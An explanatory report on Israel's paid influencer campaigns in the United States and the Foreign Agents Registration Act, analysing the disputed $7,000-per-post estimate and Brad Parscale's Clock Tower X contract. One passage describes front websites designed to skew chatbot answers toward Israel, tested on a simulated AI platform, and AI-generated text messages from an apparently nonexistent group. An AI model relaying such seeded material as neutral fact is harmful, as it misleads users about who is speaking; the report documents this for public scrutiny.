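# Paid Influencers in Israel's US Campaign and the Foreign Agents Registration Act

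## Why Israel began paying American influencers, and what US law asks of foreign agents

In 2025 a newly formed firm called Bridges Partners took on a June-to-November campaign to pay social media influencers in the United States on behalf of the Israeli government. The campaign came to light that September because the firm registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law that requires people who do certain work for foreign interests to register with the Justice Department and disclose that work. The firm's filing did not name the influencers, and none of them had registered by mid-2026. It is still disputed whether the law required them to register.

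Much of what the public knows about the campaign comes from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a less interventionist US foreign policy. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher there, described the filing in the institute's magazine, Responsible Statecraft. The institute later asked the Justice Department to step in, so it is also a party to the argument.

### Why Israel turned to direct paid work

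Israelis call their country's public diplomacy *hasbara*, Hebrew for "explanation". For decades, American groups did much of the work of keeping Americans on Israel's side. One of them is the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), which lobbies Congress with American donors' money. The Quincy Institute's *The Eighth Front*, a study of Israeli spending on influence, traces a shift toward hired firms after the Hamas attack of October 2023 and the war in Gaza that followed. American support was falling, and Israel could tell a hired firm whom to reach and what to say, which it could not do with an independent ally.

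That account is broadly persuasive, though the change was less abrupt than it suggests. By the institute's figures, registered agents for Israel spent $185 million between 2016 and 2023, or about $23 million a year, and Israeli clients have spent a little over $100 million since 2023. The pace of spending did not change greatly until a steep rise in 2026, but the kind of work changed earlier. The World Zionist Organization, one of the largest older spenders, used most of its money for everyday operations, whereas several of the firms that registered in 2025 were hired to persuade Americans online.

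Israel's falling support among Americans explains the urgency. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center found that favourable opinion of Israel among Republicans under 50 had dropped 15 points in three years, to below half. In July 2025 Gallup found that only 9 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 approved of Israel's military action in Gaza. Support on the left had been falling for years, but Israeli officials were unprepared for the decline on the right. Jon Hoffman of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the Quincy Institute after a research trip to Israel that officials there had always counted on the American right and had no plan for losing it. The decline then continued, with a new Pew poll finding that 57 percent of Republicans under 50 held a negative view of Israel, according to a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report that The Jerusalem Post carried in April 2026.

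Foreign Ministry officials were already targeting the America First movement around President Trump. In a procurement document from the summer of 2025, they wrote that it was "vital for Israel that this movement adopts a pro-Israel stance". The ministry gave the advocacy organisation Israel365 $93,000 to take 16 influencers under 30 to Israel. Free trips were the usual method. A conservative influencer with knowledge of them told the Quincy Institute that Israel typically covers flights and accommodation but does not pay people directly. The Bridges Partners campaign, by contrast, included money for the influencers themselves.

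The budget grew at the same time. For 2025 the Foreign Ministry received an extra 545 million shekels for public diplomacy, about $149 million, according to The Times of Israel's *Massive public diplomacy budget boost approved for foreign ministry*. For 2026 the allocation was 2.35 billion shekels, which The New Arab's *Israel to quadruple hasbara spend in bid to salvage international reputation* (2025) converted to $729 million. The Quincy Institute puts the 2025 figure higher, at more than $190 million. The difference roughly matches a 150-million-shekel supplement that Haaretz reported in September 2025. By either estimate, the budget at least tripled in a year. Gideon Sa'ar, the foreign minister, argued in December 2025 that such spending should be "like investing in jets, bombs and missile interceptors". The scholars the Jewish Telegraphic Agency interviewed mostly doubted that any sum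 would help while Israel's policies stayed the same.

Paid influencers account for very little of this money. The agency's breakdown of the 2025 allocation lists about $50 million for international social media advertising and roughly $40 million for hosting foreign delegations, compared with a maximum of $900,000 for the Bridges Partners campaign. The influencers drew attention out of proportion to their cost, partly because of a remark by Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. London Freelance, a British journalists' newsletter, reported that he met 20 pro-Israel American influencers at the Israeli consulate in New York on 26 September 2025. "We have to fight back," he said that day. "How do we fight back? Our influencers."

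Four days later, Responsible Statecraft's *Israel is paying influencers $7,000 per post* opened with those words and went on to the Bridges Partners invoices. Nobody has shown that Bridges Partners was paying the influencers who met Netanyahu, although reading the two together suggests it. The Quincy Institute itself has since written that this is unclear.

### From the Foreign Ministry to an American contractor

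Money from the Foreign Ministry usually reaches American firms through intermediaries. One is Israel's Government Advertising Agency, known as Lapam. The trade site Everything-PR reports that most of the recent contracts ran on Lapam's behalf through the German arm of Havas, a French-owned advertising group. Havas then hires the American contractor, which pays its own staff, suppliers and, in the Bridges Partners case, influencers.

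The contractors' filings with the US government confirm this chain, though each describes it differently. A partner in Bridges Partners gave the client as "Government of Israel through Havas Media Group Germany" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Short Form Registration Statement* (2025). A media relations firm wrote "LAPAM (through Havas Media Group USA LLC)" in an exhibit it filed with the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) in July 2026. Clock Tower X, the firm of Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, entered only "HAVAS Media Network" on the form it sent to the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) in June 2026, which does not by itself show that the client was Israel.

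Havas's work for Israel began with campaigns to promote tourism, and by Haaretz's tally the company has received more than $100 million from the Israeli government since 2018. Communicate Online's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?* quotes Politico as crediting Havas with "the lion's share" of Israel's FARA-registered work in the United States. A Havas employee told the Quincy Institute that Israel needed a middleman with a large network of creative agencies and media contacts. In September 2025 alone, three American firms, all formed that summer, registered for work obtained through Havas. *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) put the combined value of their contracts at $10 million or more.

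Two of those three firms are easy to confuse. Bridges Partners ran a cohort of 14 to 18 influencers under the name Esther Project, and the estimate of about $7,000 a post applies only to them. Clock Tower X held a separate, larger contract, initially worth $6 million, for digital content aimed mostly at Gen Z, people born from about 1997 to 2012. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* described that contract without mentioning the cohort. Retellings often merge the two firms because they registered within eight days of each other, were both paid through Havas, and both worked on social media platforms popular with young people. The first Jewish Telegraphic Agency story on the filings, which The Forward published, described them as separate parts of a "two-track influence operation". Later reports that Parscale's firm was paying influencers of its own have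 added to the confusion. If those reports are right, the payments belong to a separate network under a separate contract.

### What FARA asks

Congress passed FARA in 1938, mainly out of concern about propaganda from Nazi Germany. The law allows people to work for a foreign government and repeat its arguments, but requires them to do so openly. The U.S. Department of Justice (2025) gives the purpose on its forms as registration and "public disclosure", and warns of a penalty for withholding the information.

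Under the law, a "foreign principal" is the foreign government, political party, company or person for whom someone acts, and whoever does the work is an "agent of a foreign principal", or "foreign agent" for short. The status does not imply espionage, and many ordinary lobbyists and public relations firms hold it. Whether someone qualifies depends roughly on whether they act at a foreign principal's request or under its direction, and on what the work is for. Trying to sway the American public on policy can count, as can approaching officials, so the law could apply to someone who only posts videos.

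The firm or person that takes on the work files the main registration and becomes the registrant. The registrant also files a separate Exhibit A describing each foreign principal, and an Exhibit B, which must include a copy of every written agreement with that principal or the terms of any oral one. The Justice Department publishes these filings online, and Cleveland-Stout found the Bridges Partners invoices in one such exhibit.

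Individuals who work on a registrant's foreign account file a short form. They give their addresses, nationality and citizenship, name the foreign principal, and state their connection with the registrant, such as partner, employee, consultant or subcontractor. People were still filing these forms for Clock Tower X in the summer of 2026, including one received on 31 July (U.S. Department of Justice, *Short Form Registration Statement*, 2026).

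Every six months the registrant must also file a supplemental statement listing its activities, receipts and payments. This statement is often more useful than the contract, which shows only what the parties planned. SKDK, a Democratic-aligned public affairs firm, signed a $600,000 deal with Israel in April 2025 and dropped it in September after the news site Sludge reported on a plan to amplify pro-Israel posts with bots. In its supplemental statement, SKDK reported receiving $150,000. Another contractor, Targeted Communications, listed 61 contacts with media networks in one month, 27 of them with Fox News.

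A supplemental statement reaches the public months after the event and may go unread. The conspicuous statement is a label on the material itself that tells people, as they watch or read it, whom the distributor is acting for. A lawyer who specialises in FARA told Responsible Statecraft that disclosure serves the public's right to know who is contacting them. The rule works less well for short videos because, as Kurunç (2026) points out in *Israel-Backed Debaters to Film Americans for Viral Videos, FARA Shows*, clips can lose the context that a label gives as they spread from one account to another.

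FARA does not apply to an American simply for supporting Israel. AIPAC does not register because, by its own account, its money comes from Americans and it "takes no direction" from foreign governments or individuals. The Quincy Institute calls the independence of such groups nominal, but writes that FARA does not require them to register. Staying outside FARA also has practical advantages. Americans can give money to candidates, which federal law forbids foreign nationals to do. In a leaked 2018 memo about American groups that took Israeli money, Israeli officials noted that donors did not want to give to organisations registered under FARA. By hiring people directly, Israel gains control over the message but gives up those advantages and leaves a paper trail.

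### Timeline, June 2025 to November 2026

- June 2025: Bridges Partners formed in Delaware, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, and the period that its influencer invoices cover began.
- 18 September 2025: Clock Tower X registered under FARA.
- 26 September 2025: Bridges Partners registered. Netanyahu met the influencers in New York on the same day.
- 30 September 2025: Responsible Statecraft published its estimate of about $7,000 a post.
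- 12 November 2025: The Quincy Institute and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the Justice Department about the cohort, as reported by Cleveland-Stout, in *Groups demand Israeli influencers register as foreign agents*.
- March 2026: Israel's parliament passed the 2026 budget, with its enlarged sum for public diplomacy.
- 28 May 2026: Cleveland-Stout and Sweet (2026), in *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money*, traced payments from Parscale's firm to companies that his allies run.
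- 14 July 2026: Time magazine's investigation of a paid influencer network that Parscale had built became news in Israel through Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026).
- 19 July 2026: A Wall Street Journal investigation followed, with new details of AI-generated text messages and approaches to celebrities, which Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) summarised.
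- 28 October 2026: Starboard, a Virginia digital marketing firm, registered for a $500,000 "persuasion pilot". Shaw (2026), in *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'*, identified the intermediary as LDRS Group, an influencer marketing firm in Tel Aviv, and not Havas.
- 20 November 2026: Bimot Digital, also of Tel Aviv and also working through LDRS, registered for a $250,000 project to film Israeli debaters arguing with Americans. Participants registered too, Kurunç reported, including one with a disclosed fee of $3,139.

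## What the Bridges Partners filing shows, and where the $7,000 figure comes from

The Justice Department received the Bridges Partners registration, number 7652, on 26 September 2025. The firm also submitted a short form for one of its owners and an exhibit with the paperwork for an "Influencer Campaign". The exhibit contains a budget and a posting plan but no price per post. Cleveland-Stout calculated the figure of about $7,000, which depends on several choices he made.

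Responsible Statecraft, in Cleveland-Stout's article, and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA), in *Inside Israel's 'Esther Project'* (2025), both reported the filing on 30 September 2025, each calling it previously unreported. They differed over how many posts the influencers were supposed to make. On JTA's reading, the price per post is about a tenth of the published figure.

### The firm and the Esther Project

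Two Israeli consultants, Uri Steinberg and Yair Levi, each own half of Bridges Partners. The firm gave a business address in Washington's Capitol Hill neighbourhood. It enlisted Nadav Shtrauchler, a former major in the Israeli military's spokesperson unit, and hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, which had earlier worked for the Israeli spyware company NSO Group. Cleveland-Stout told the journalist Glenn Greenwald in the autumn of 2025 that Bridges Partners was "kind of a ghost", with no website or LinkedIn page, according to the transcript in acTVism's *Israel's DESPERATE Propaganda Push*.

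Steinberg described his work in a single line on the short form he sent to the U.S. Department of Justice, saying he would "assist with promoting cultural interchange" between the two countries. He repeated that line in the space for describing any political activity. Only the exhibit shows that the project involved paying people to post on Instagram and TikTok.

In his answer about pay, Steinberg named no salary or fee and wrote that his compensation "will be determined after all project expenses have been paid". So at least one of the owners expected to be paid from whatever money was left over, which affects any attempt to calculate the influencers' share by subtraction.

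The campaign shares its name with Project Esther, a plan against antisemitism that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, announced in October 2024. Responsible Statecraft describes that plan as an effort to brand critics of Israel as part of a terrorist support network. JTA wrote that it was unclear whether the two projects were linked. A Heritage spokesperson told Responsible Statecraft that there was "no connection", and none of the reporting on the filing contradicts this. The shared name is weak evidence of a link, since Esther is the biblical queen who saves the Jews of Persia from a massacre, and either group could have thought of her independently.

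### A $900,000 budget in monthly steps

JTA gave the fullest account of the money, in a story that The Forward also ran as *Israel's secret 'Esther Project'*. The budget included $60,000 for recruiting influencers and developing a concept, then $140,000 for the phase in which the first influencers started posting. Monthly allocations of up to $250,000 followed, and then $50,000 for winding up and reporting on the results. The first two sums and the last add up to $250,000, which leaves $650,000 of the $900,000 for the monthly allocations.

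The intake of influencers followed the same steps. Five or six would begin creating content, and three more groups of three or four would join them, for a total of 14 to 18. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Who are the 'influencers' Israel is paying $7k per post?*, posting was due to start in July. With June for recruitment and November for winding up, that leaves four months of posting, one for each group.

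Bridges Partners also planned work largely unrelated to influencers' fees. JTA found payments to contractors for content production, legal compliance and campaign analytics. Later phases included "matching with Israeli content partners" and partnerships with American marketing agencies. All of this was to be paid for from a budget that JTA and Columbia Journalism Review both describe as a maximum. JTA reported that the firm had received nearly $200,000 by the time of the filing, about the total for the first two steps of the schedule.

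### How Cleveland-Stout reached $7,000

Cleveland-Stout subtracted from the budget the legal, banking and marketing fees and other project service costs that Bridges Partners had listed up to 16 September. That left $552,946, which he treated as the influencers' money for June to September. He then divided it by the 75 to 90 posts he understood the firm to expect from the cohort in that time.

- With 90 posts, $552,946 ÷ 90 = $6,143 a post.
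- With 75 posts, $552,946 ÷ 75 = $7,372 a post.

The article's headline rounded this to $7,000 and stated as fact that Israel "is paying" that much. But the text called the $552,946 an estimate and noted that the filing gave no breakdown between influencers and production.

According to HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media watchdog, each phase of the order includes the line "Post volume: approx. 25–30". Three phases would total 75 to 90 posts, so the post count Cleveland-Stout divided by covers July, August and September. A fourth phase in October would bring the total to between 100 and 120.

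It is less clear whether the money covers the same months as the posts. The article appears to subtract the costs from the whole $900,000, which would put those costs at $347,054. The remaining $552,946 would then include money for October and November, although the posts stopped in September. Dividing that by the number of posts in all four months would lower the price per post to between $4,608 and $5,529, and any costs after 16 September would lower it further.

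However, he may have started from a smaller sum. The budget for June to September was between $600,000 and $700,000, depending on how much of the $650,000 fell in October. The same subtraction would then imply costs of roughly $47,000 to $147,000, and the periods would match to within two weeks. This seems more likely, because a new firm that had received less than $200,000 would have struggled to spend $347,054 by mid-September. The article does not show the subtraction, so this is an inference. If it is correct, the mismatch in months has little effect on the estimate.

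### What HonestReporting got right

HonestReporting published a point-by-point critique in October 2025. The group has an interest in the matter, because according to the Quincy Institute, the Foreign Ministry team that planned Israel's 2025 public diplomacy programme met with it while deciding how to spend the money. But its objections are about what the filing contains, and some of them are good.

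The best objection to the $7,000 figure is that the $900,000 was a single pool. The order describes the monthly sums as covering "payments for influencers and production" and doesn't split them between the two. Cleveland-Stout subtracted the costs that Bridges Partners had listed and assigned everything left to the influencers. This overstates their share, because the remainder also had to cover filming and editing still to come, as well as payments to the owners, if Steinberg's short form is a guide.

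How much difference this makes depends on production costs, which nobody outside the project knows. The Freelance, the British journalists' newsletter that reported Netanyahu's New York meeting, tried to allow for them in *Can you get $7000 per propaganda post?*. The $50,000 for November came with no mention of influencer payments, so the newsletter supposed that Bridges Partners might be taking that much every month as its fee. Six months of fees would total $300,000, leaving $600,000, or $6,000 per post for 100 posts and $5,000 per post for 120. The newsletter expected production to take at least half of that, which would leave the influencer with $3,000 or less.

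The monthly fee and the production share are both guesses, as the newsletter acknowledged when it described the order as full of "makey-uppy numbers". Still, its guess about production is at least as reasonable as assuming that all the remaining money went to influencers. If half of Cleveland-Stout's $552,946 went to production, his method would give between $3,072 and $3,686 a post.

HonestReporting also objects to how Cleveland-Stout used the list of costs, pointing out that it is an appendix to the same filing and does not connect the expenses to influencer work. Whether the list counts as a separate document doesn't affect the arithmetic, but the missing connection means his estimate could be too high or too low. If some of those legal and banking costs were paid from other money, he subtracted too much, and more was left for the influencers than he supposed.

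Other objections are weaker. HonestReporting calls it "simply bad math" to divide the budget by projected posts, but this is a normal way to find a planned price per post. The mistake was in the headline, which presented the result as what people actually received. HonestReporting also stresses that the 14 to 18 influencers were a projection, with no names or contracts to show that they ever joined. That is a fair warning about the size of the cohort, but Cleveland-Stout's calculation doesn't use the number of influencers.

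HonestReporting found the words "No Contract" on each section of the order and concludes that the document was a proposal, with phases that nobody had finalised. Cleveland-Stout calls the same papers invoices, and the complaint that Public Citizen and the Quincy Institute later sent to the Justice Department refers to a contract. The label is a good reason to doubt that Bridges Partners had a firm right to the full $900,000. It does not show that the campaign never began, because the firm had already received nearly $200,000.

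Even HonestReporting calls the $7,000 figure a "plausible arithmetic result of a chain of assumptions", which is about right. Its claim that nothing in the filing supports the figure goes further than its own analysis, since the filing gives both the budget and the post volumes. Its defense of the campaign as ordinary public diplomacy has no bearing on the figure.

### Whose 25 to 30 posts?

The largest uncertainty may be whether the 25 to 30 posts were expected from the whole cohort or from each influencer, an issue HonestReporting did not raise. Cleveland-Stout took the figure as the cohort's total for each phase. JTA applied it to individuals, reporting that each influencer was "expected to post roughly 25 to 30 pieces of content per month".

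The wording that HonestReporting quotes supports Cleveland-Stout's reading. The "post volume" of a phase most naturally means the total for that phase, and the quoted words don't mention individual influencers. The Freelance read it the same way. The numbers also fit the first intake, since five influencers making five posts each would produce 25, and six would produce 30.

A shared total of 25 to 30 posts fits the later intakes badly, because the number stays the same in every phase while the cohort roughly triples. By October, 14 to 18 people would be sharing those posts, fewer than two each, in a period when the monthly budget could reach $250,000. The constant figure makes more sense if it is a target for each person, as JTA reads it. A post a day or slightly less is also an ordinary pace for someone who makes short videos for a living.

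JTA's reading changes the price drastically. Suppose that influencers kept posting once they had joined:

- In July, 5 to 6 influencers would make 125 to 180 posts.
- In August, 8 to 10 influencers would make 200 to 300 posts.
- In September, 11 to 14 influencers would make 275 to 420 posts.

That comes to 600 to 900 posts by the end of September. Dividing Cleveland-Stout's $552,946 by those totals gives $614 to $922 a post. If each group posted only in its first month, the total would be 275 to 420 posts, at $1,317 to $2,011 each. Either way, the figure is far below $7,000 even without adjusting for production or timing.

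The table compares the main possibilities. The last two rows use the entire budget and all four months of posting, so they show what Israel planned to spend per post, whoever received the money.

| Assumption | Money | Posts | Price per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland-Stout's estimate | $552,946 | 75–90 | $6,143–$7,372 |
| The same, with October's posts added | $552,946 | 100–120 | $4,608–$5,529 |
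| The same as the first row, with half spent on production | $276,473 | 75–90 | $3,072–$3,686 |
| JTA's reading, July to September | $552,946 | 600–900 | $614–$922 |
| Whole budget, posts shared by the cohort | $900,000 | 100–120 | $7,500–$9,000 |
| Whole budget, JTA's reading | $900,000 | 950–1,440 | $625–$947 |

The cohort reading is somewhat better supported because it follows the wording of the order. If it is right, $7,000 is close to what each post would have cost Israel, and probably well above what an influencer would have kept. But the evidence is too weak to rule out JTA's reading, under which an influencer might have made far more posts and earned several hundred dollars for each.

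A monthly figure is a little less sensitive to this problem because it doesn't depend on how many posts the influencers made. The first posting phase had $140,000 for five or six influencers, or about $23,000 to $28,000 per person, including production and the agency's costs. Even if only a third of the money reached them, they would have earned roughly $8,000 to $9,000 each that month.

A payment from another Israeli campaign run through Havas is a rough comparison for the $7,000 figure. The Quincy Institute found that Israel paid one influencer $8,000 for work in the second half of January 2024. That contract did not identify which posts were sponsored either, so the price per post can't be calculated from it.

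### What happened to the figure afterwards

The estimate lost its qualifications as it spread. Middle East Eye's *Israel paying US influencers to reverse negative public opinion* reported that a post could earn as much as $6,000, "with some garnering upwards of $7,000". This treated the low and high ends of Cleveland-Stout's estimate as different levels of pay. His range reflected uncertainty about the number of posts, and he had no evidence that some influencers earned more than others.

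According to acTVism's transcript of his interview with Greenwald, Cleveland-Stout said the price was so high because foreign governments usually pay more than domestic clients for lobbying, and a client as controversial as Israel would have to pay even more. Both points are plausible, but he had inferred the price, and reasons why it might be high do not help to confirm it. If the influencers were each making 25 to 30 posts a month, the price would not be unusually high.

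By November 2025, Cleveland-Stout was more cautious, referring to "an estimated $7,000 per post" in an article about the complaint to the Justice Department. He also wrote there that the cohort had been posting for five months, though the plan called for posting from July, which would make it a little over four. He did not identify any of the posts. Responsible Statecraft searched X, TikTok and Instagram in the autumn for FARA labels carrying the firm's name and found none. Without labels or names, outsiders cannot count the posts, so they cannot check the estimate against what the influencers did.

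The paid influencers' names were still missing in 2026. Cleveland-Stout had told Greenwald that many people hold strongly pro-Israel views without being paid, and that the public could not tell them apart from the paid influencers. One commentator told Columbia Journalism Review that neither Israel nor Bridges Partners had paid him for his visit to the Kerem Shalom crossing on the Gaza border.

Cleveland-Stout discussed Israel's American campaigns again on a podcast on 13 May 2026. According to the summary in *The Kyle Anzalone Show with Nick Cleveland-Stout Exposes Israel's MASSIVE Campaign* (Anzalone, 2026), the conversation covered plans to send phone advertisements to churchgoers, lobbying by the evangelical ministry Eagles' Wings, Parscale's contract, and weak enforcement of FARA. The summary does not mention the Bridges Partners cohort or the $7,000 estimate, and no other remark he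 made about the estimate that month has come to light. The Quincy Institute's 2026 study of Israeli influence spending repeats the $900,000 budget and the 14 to 18 influencers, but its discussion of the campaign gives no price per post.

A supplemental statement from Bridges Partners could replace much of this guesswork. The firm registered in late September 2025, so its first six-month reporting period would have ended in late March 2026. The statement for that period should show how much of the $900,000 arrived and where it went. The amount could be far less than planned, as it was for SKDK. No supplemental statement from Bridges Partners for 2026 has turned up, although one may be in the Justice Department's register. If it lists payments to influencers by name, readers could calculate what each person earned, but they would still have to find the posts to calculate a price per post.

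## Parscale's Gen Z contract and the influencers he was reported to pay

Brad Parscale's contract with Havas mainly covers online content and advertising, and published accounts of its terms mention no payments to influencers. Ten months after he registered, unnamed people told Time magazine that his network was paying influencers. Parscale has since said he did not hire influencers for Israel.

### What Israel ordered

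Clock Tower X drafted the contract on 27 August 2025, according to Responsible Statecraft, and it ran to the end of December. Each month the firm had to produce at least 100 original pieces (videos, graphics, audio or text) and 5,000 variants of them. At least 80 percent of the content had to be tailored to Gen Z, on podcasts and platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube.

Shaw reported that the firm also promised 50 million paid impressions a month at an average cost of less than $2 per thousand. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so the same person can account for many of them without paying attention to any. At that price, the firm could have met the target for less than $100,000 a month, a fifteenth of the $1.5 million that Israel was paying. Clock Tower X had also agreed to add matching funds of its own, which the published contract values don't include.

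The stated purpose was a nationwide campaign "to combat antisemitism", and the contract gave few details of the messages. A Foreign Ministry official told Time that the campaign also aimed to stop young conservatives drifting away from Israel, and Parscale acknowledged this to the magazine. His contact at the ministry was its chief of staff, Eran Shayovich, whose LinkedIn profile described a campaign called "project 545". The number matches the ministry's extra 545 million shekels for 2025.

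Israel wanted evidence that the campaign changed opinions as well as reached people. Clock Tower X had to give it a research report on American opinion within 30 days, and the contract made "sentiment movement" among the audience a measure of performance, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging*. Parscale's firm also had to work Israel's messages into the output of Salem Media, a conservative Christian broadcaster where he is chief strategy officer. Salem and Parscale say they do not pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel and that the money bought online advertising.

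### From $6 million to $46.5 million

Published figures for the contract differ by a factor of almost eight because they measure different things.

- $6 million was the price of the original contract, at $1.5 million a month for four months. Time was still giving the monthly rate as $1.5 million in July 2026, when the scheduled rate was three times as high.
- $9 million comes from a filing of 26 December 2025. The journalist Jack Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, described it as an increase from $6 million. The Washington Examiner broke it down into a $6 million lump sum and $3 million for advertising.
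- "Over $15 million" is the amount Clock Tower X had received from Havas, according to the supplemental statement that Cleveland-Stout and Sweet described in The Intercept in May 2026.
- $31.5 million is the total of a payment schedule that Clock Tower X (2026) filed on 7 June. It lists $4.5 million for "Digital Advertising" in each month from April to October 2026.
- $46.5 million is the value that the Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots How to Talk About Gaza* and a later Responsible Statecraft article both give for the contract. It equals the $15 million received plus the $31.5 million scheduled.

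The Wall Street Journal's figure of more than $45 million is probably the same $46.5 million total, rounded down. Both figures cover more than one agreement. The firm had received about a third of the $46.5 million by the time of its supplemental statement and was scheduled to receive the rest later. Its next supplemental statement should show how much of the scheduled money arrived.

It is unclear whether the $9 million included the original $6 million. Poulson's account suggests that it did, and Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reported in April 2026 that Israel had paid the firm $9 million so far. But $6 million plus a further $9 million would be $15 million, close to what the firm reported receiving. If the total was $9 million, Israel must have paid the firm another $6 million or more under some other arrangement before the firm completed its statement. The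 answer would have little effect on the $46.5 million figure, which is calculated from the firm's reported receipts.

### Where the money went

Parscale's firm passed on about $13 million of the first $15 million it received. The largest recipient, SparkFire Technologies, received about $6 million for an AI text-messaging campaign. Portman Road Strategies, run by the Republican strategist Mike Shields, received just under $5 million for media placement, consulting, polling and advertising. A Salem subsidiary received more than $500,000 for advertisements, and Three Tech, a software company, received nearly as much. Those four received about $12 million in total. The Intercept's article names no influencer among the recipients.

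This is weak evidence that influencers were not paid. A registrant reports its own payments, but payments made by a subcontractor may not appear. The statement also came out in May, before the posts that prompted Time's investigation.

The work had moved far from videos for young people and included text messages sent by SparkFire. Ynetnews, summarising the Journal's investigation, reported that Americans received millions of messages from senders with names such as Emma and Sarah, who said they belonged to "Friends for Peace". The Journal found no sign that the group existed as a nonprofit or a company. When its reporters asked Parscale whether it was a real organisation, he replied, "What do you define as a real organization?"

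The contract also called for websites "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", meaning chatbot answers more favourable to Israel. By March 2026 the Washington Examiner had counted 11 such sites, including Allyvia and Factsignal, which looked like independent organisations at first glance. Market Brew, a search-modelling company in which Parscale's firm invests, built a simulated AI platform to test which pages a chatbot was most likely to use. Well-sourced, tightly organised pages in a factual tone did best. Reports conflict on whether this changed real answers. ChatGPT cited none of the sites in Axios' test, and the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them. The Journal, however, reported that chatbots sometimes linked to Allyvia, and disinformation experts who reviewed an analysis by the news site Drop Site concluded that the effort was working,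 according to the Quincy Institute. The sites carry FARA labels, and a Factsignal page that Clock Tower X (2026) filed in March states that the firm distributes it "on behalf of the State of Israel". But the label is in the footer, so a chatbot's user would have to ask for sources, open the site and scroll to the bottom to see it. If the chatbot uses the text without citing it, the user has no link to follow.

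### What Time's sources described

Time published its investigation on 13 July 2026. It began with a senior US official watching the online reaction to the temporary ceasefire that the United States and Iran had reached on 17 June. The official noticed that several influencers aligned with Trump's movement had posted nearly identical criticism of the deal, and concluded that the posts were at least partly coordinated. Ynetnews covered the report in detail.

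Three people familiar with Parscale's campaign described to Time a "network of interconnected firms" that he oversaw, or that belonged to companies he owned or had created. They said conservative influencers received suggested wording for posts on X, Instagram and TikTok in private group chats, and were paid according to the impressions and engagement (usually likes, replies and shares) that their posts generated. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted this passage of Time's report in full.

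The estimate of $7,000 a post does not apply to this arrangement, because the influencers Time described had no set price per post. The accounts of Time's investigation do not give the rate of pay, the total paid or the number of influencers, so an average cannot be calculated.

Time did not name its three sources, and "familiar with the campaign" could describe an influencer, an employee or an official who had read about it. The account is specific, though, and comes from three people. Chat logs or payment records could confirm it, but none have been published.

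Eyal Yakoby, known for his posts on X, was the only influencer who spoke about his own payment under his name. He told Time that he was paid to combat antisemitism online and had never been paid to promote a view he did not already hold. "It's not like an agency that represents you," he said. "It's more like a collaboration."

Yakoby acknowledged that he was paid for online advocacy. In Ynetnews' account, he did not say who paid him, how much, or whether the money came from Israel. His description of the work matches the stated purpose of Parscale's contract, but many American donors also pay for campaigns against antisemitism. He also did not confirm the group chats or the payment by engagement. His point about sincerity is compatible with both, since someone can agree with a message and still be given wording for it. Lawyers may disagree about whether suggested wording amounts to direction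 by a foreign principal, but that is separate from whether he believed what he posted.

Parscale told Time that it was "ridiculous" to treat every pro-Israel voice as part of a coordinated campaign, and that paying Trump's supporters to back Israel would be like paying the sun to rise. His comments are a fair warning against assuming that any particular influencer was paid. But he was arguing that payment would be unnecessary, which is not quite a denial that anyone received it.

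An Israeli official complained to Time that the country had paid Parscale "lots of money" and that "things have only gotten worse". But one contractor could hardly have reversed Israel's decline in American opinion during two unpopular wars.

### The Wall Street Journal on influencers

Six days later The Wall Street Journal reported a more direct denial from Parscale, who told the newspaper that he did not hire influencers for Israel. He was also an investor in Influentable, which pays social media influencers for posts.

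Parscale's investment gave him a financial interest in a business that could have done what Time's sources described, but it does not show that Influentable worked for Israel. The Intercept's account of the money Clock Tower X passed on does not mention the company. Parscale's denial and the sources' account can both be accurate only if another firm in the network recruited the influencers, or if he understood them to be working for a different client. The firms' payment records would be better evidence than any of these accounts.

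The Journal's other findings about influencers concern different contractors. Show Faith by Works, a group that registered in September 2025 to reach churchgoers for Israel, had planned to approach celebrities and listed the actor Chris Pratt and the basketball player Steph Curry as ideal spokesmen. It seems not to have carried out that plan. Pratt's representative said nobody had contacted him, and Curry's did not respond. The group's founder said it had since "gone in a different direction" and put most of the budget into a mobile museum.

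Yoav Davis, who founded the Instagram page Jews of NY, runs a marketing company with a contract from Israel. The work includes calls with an "influencer management team" and "contract talent management". Davis also posts about Israel himself, but the contract does not show whether those posts are part of the paid work. He does not disclose whether Israel paid for any of his posts or travel, and he did not answer the Journal's questions.

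The newspaper also found a $4,500 payment from an Israeli contractor to a company owned by the evangelical influencers Stefanie and Caleb Rouse. The documents describe it as "strategic marketing promotion" and do not specify payment for posts. The Rouses did not respond to requests for comment. As with Davis, the disclosed business payment does not establish a price for a post, and neither case has a known connection to Parscale's group chats.

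### Vance, Parscale and the Iran deal

Vice President JD Vance made the most serious accusation the same week Time published its report. On Joe Rogan's podcast, he described a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign to try to derail the negotiation" with Iran. He said influencers paid through the campaign had attacked him and the talks, which he had led until shortly before. He also accused some Israeli officials of wanting to keep the war going indefinitely. Vance did not name Parscale or Clock Tower X, but he referred to the Time article about the contract, according to the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance's claim of Israeli influence campaign*.

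Vance was in a good position to know about efforts to disrupt the negotiations, and he may have seen intelligence he could not discuss. He was also a target of the criticism and had an interest in describing it as paid. Because he cited Time, it is hard to tell whether he was confirming its findings from his own knowledge or only repeating them. His office declined to comment on Parscale's reply.

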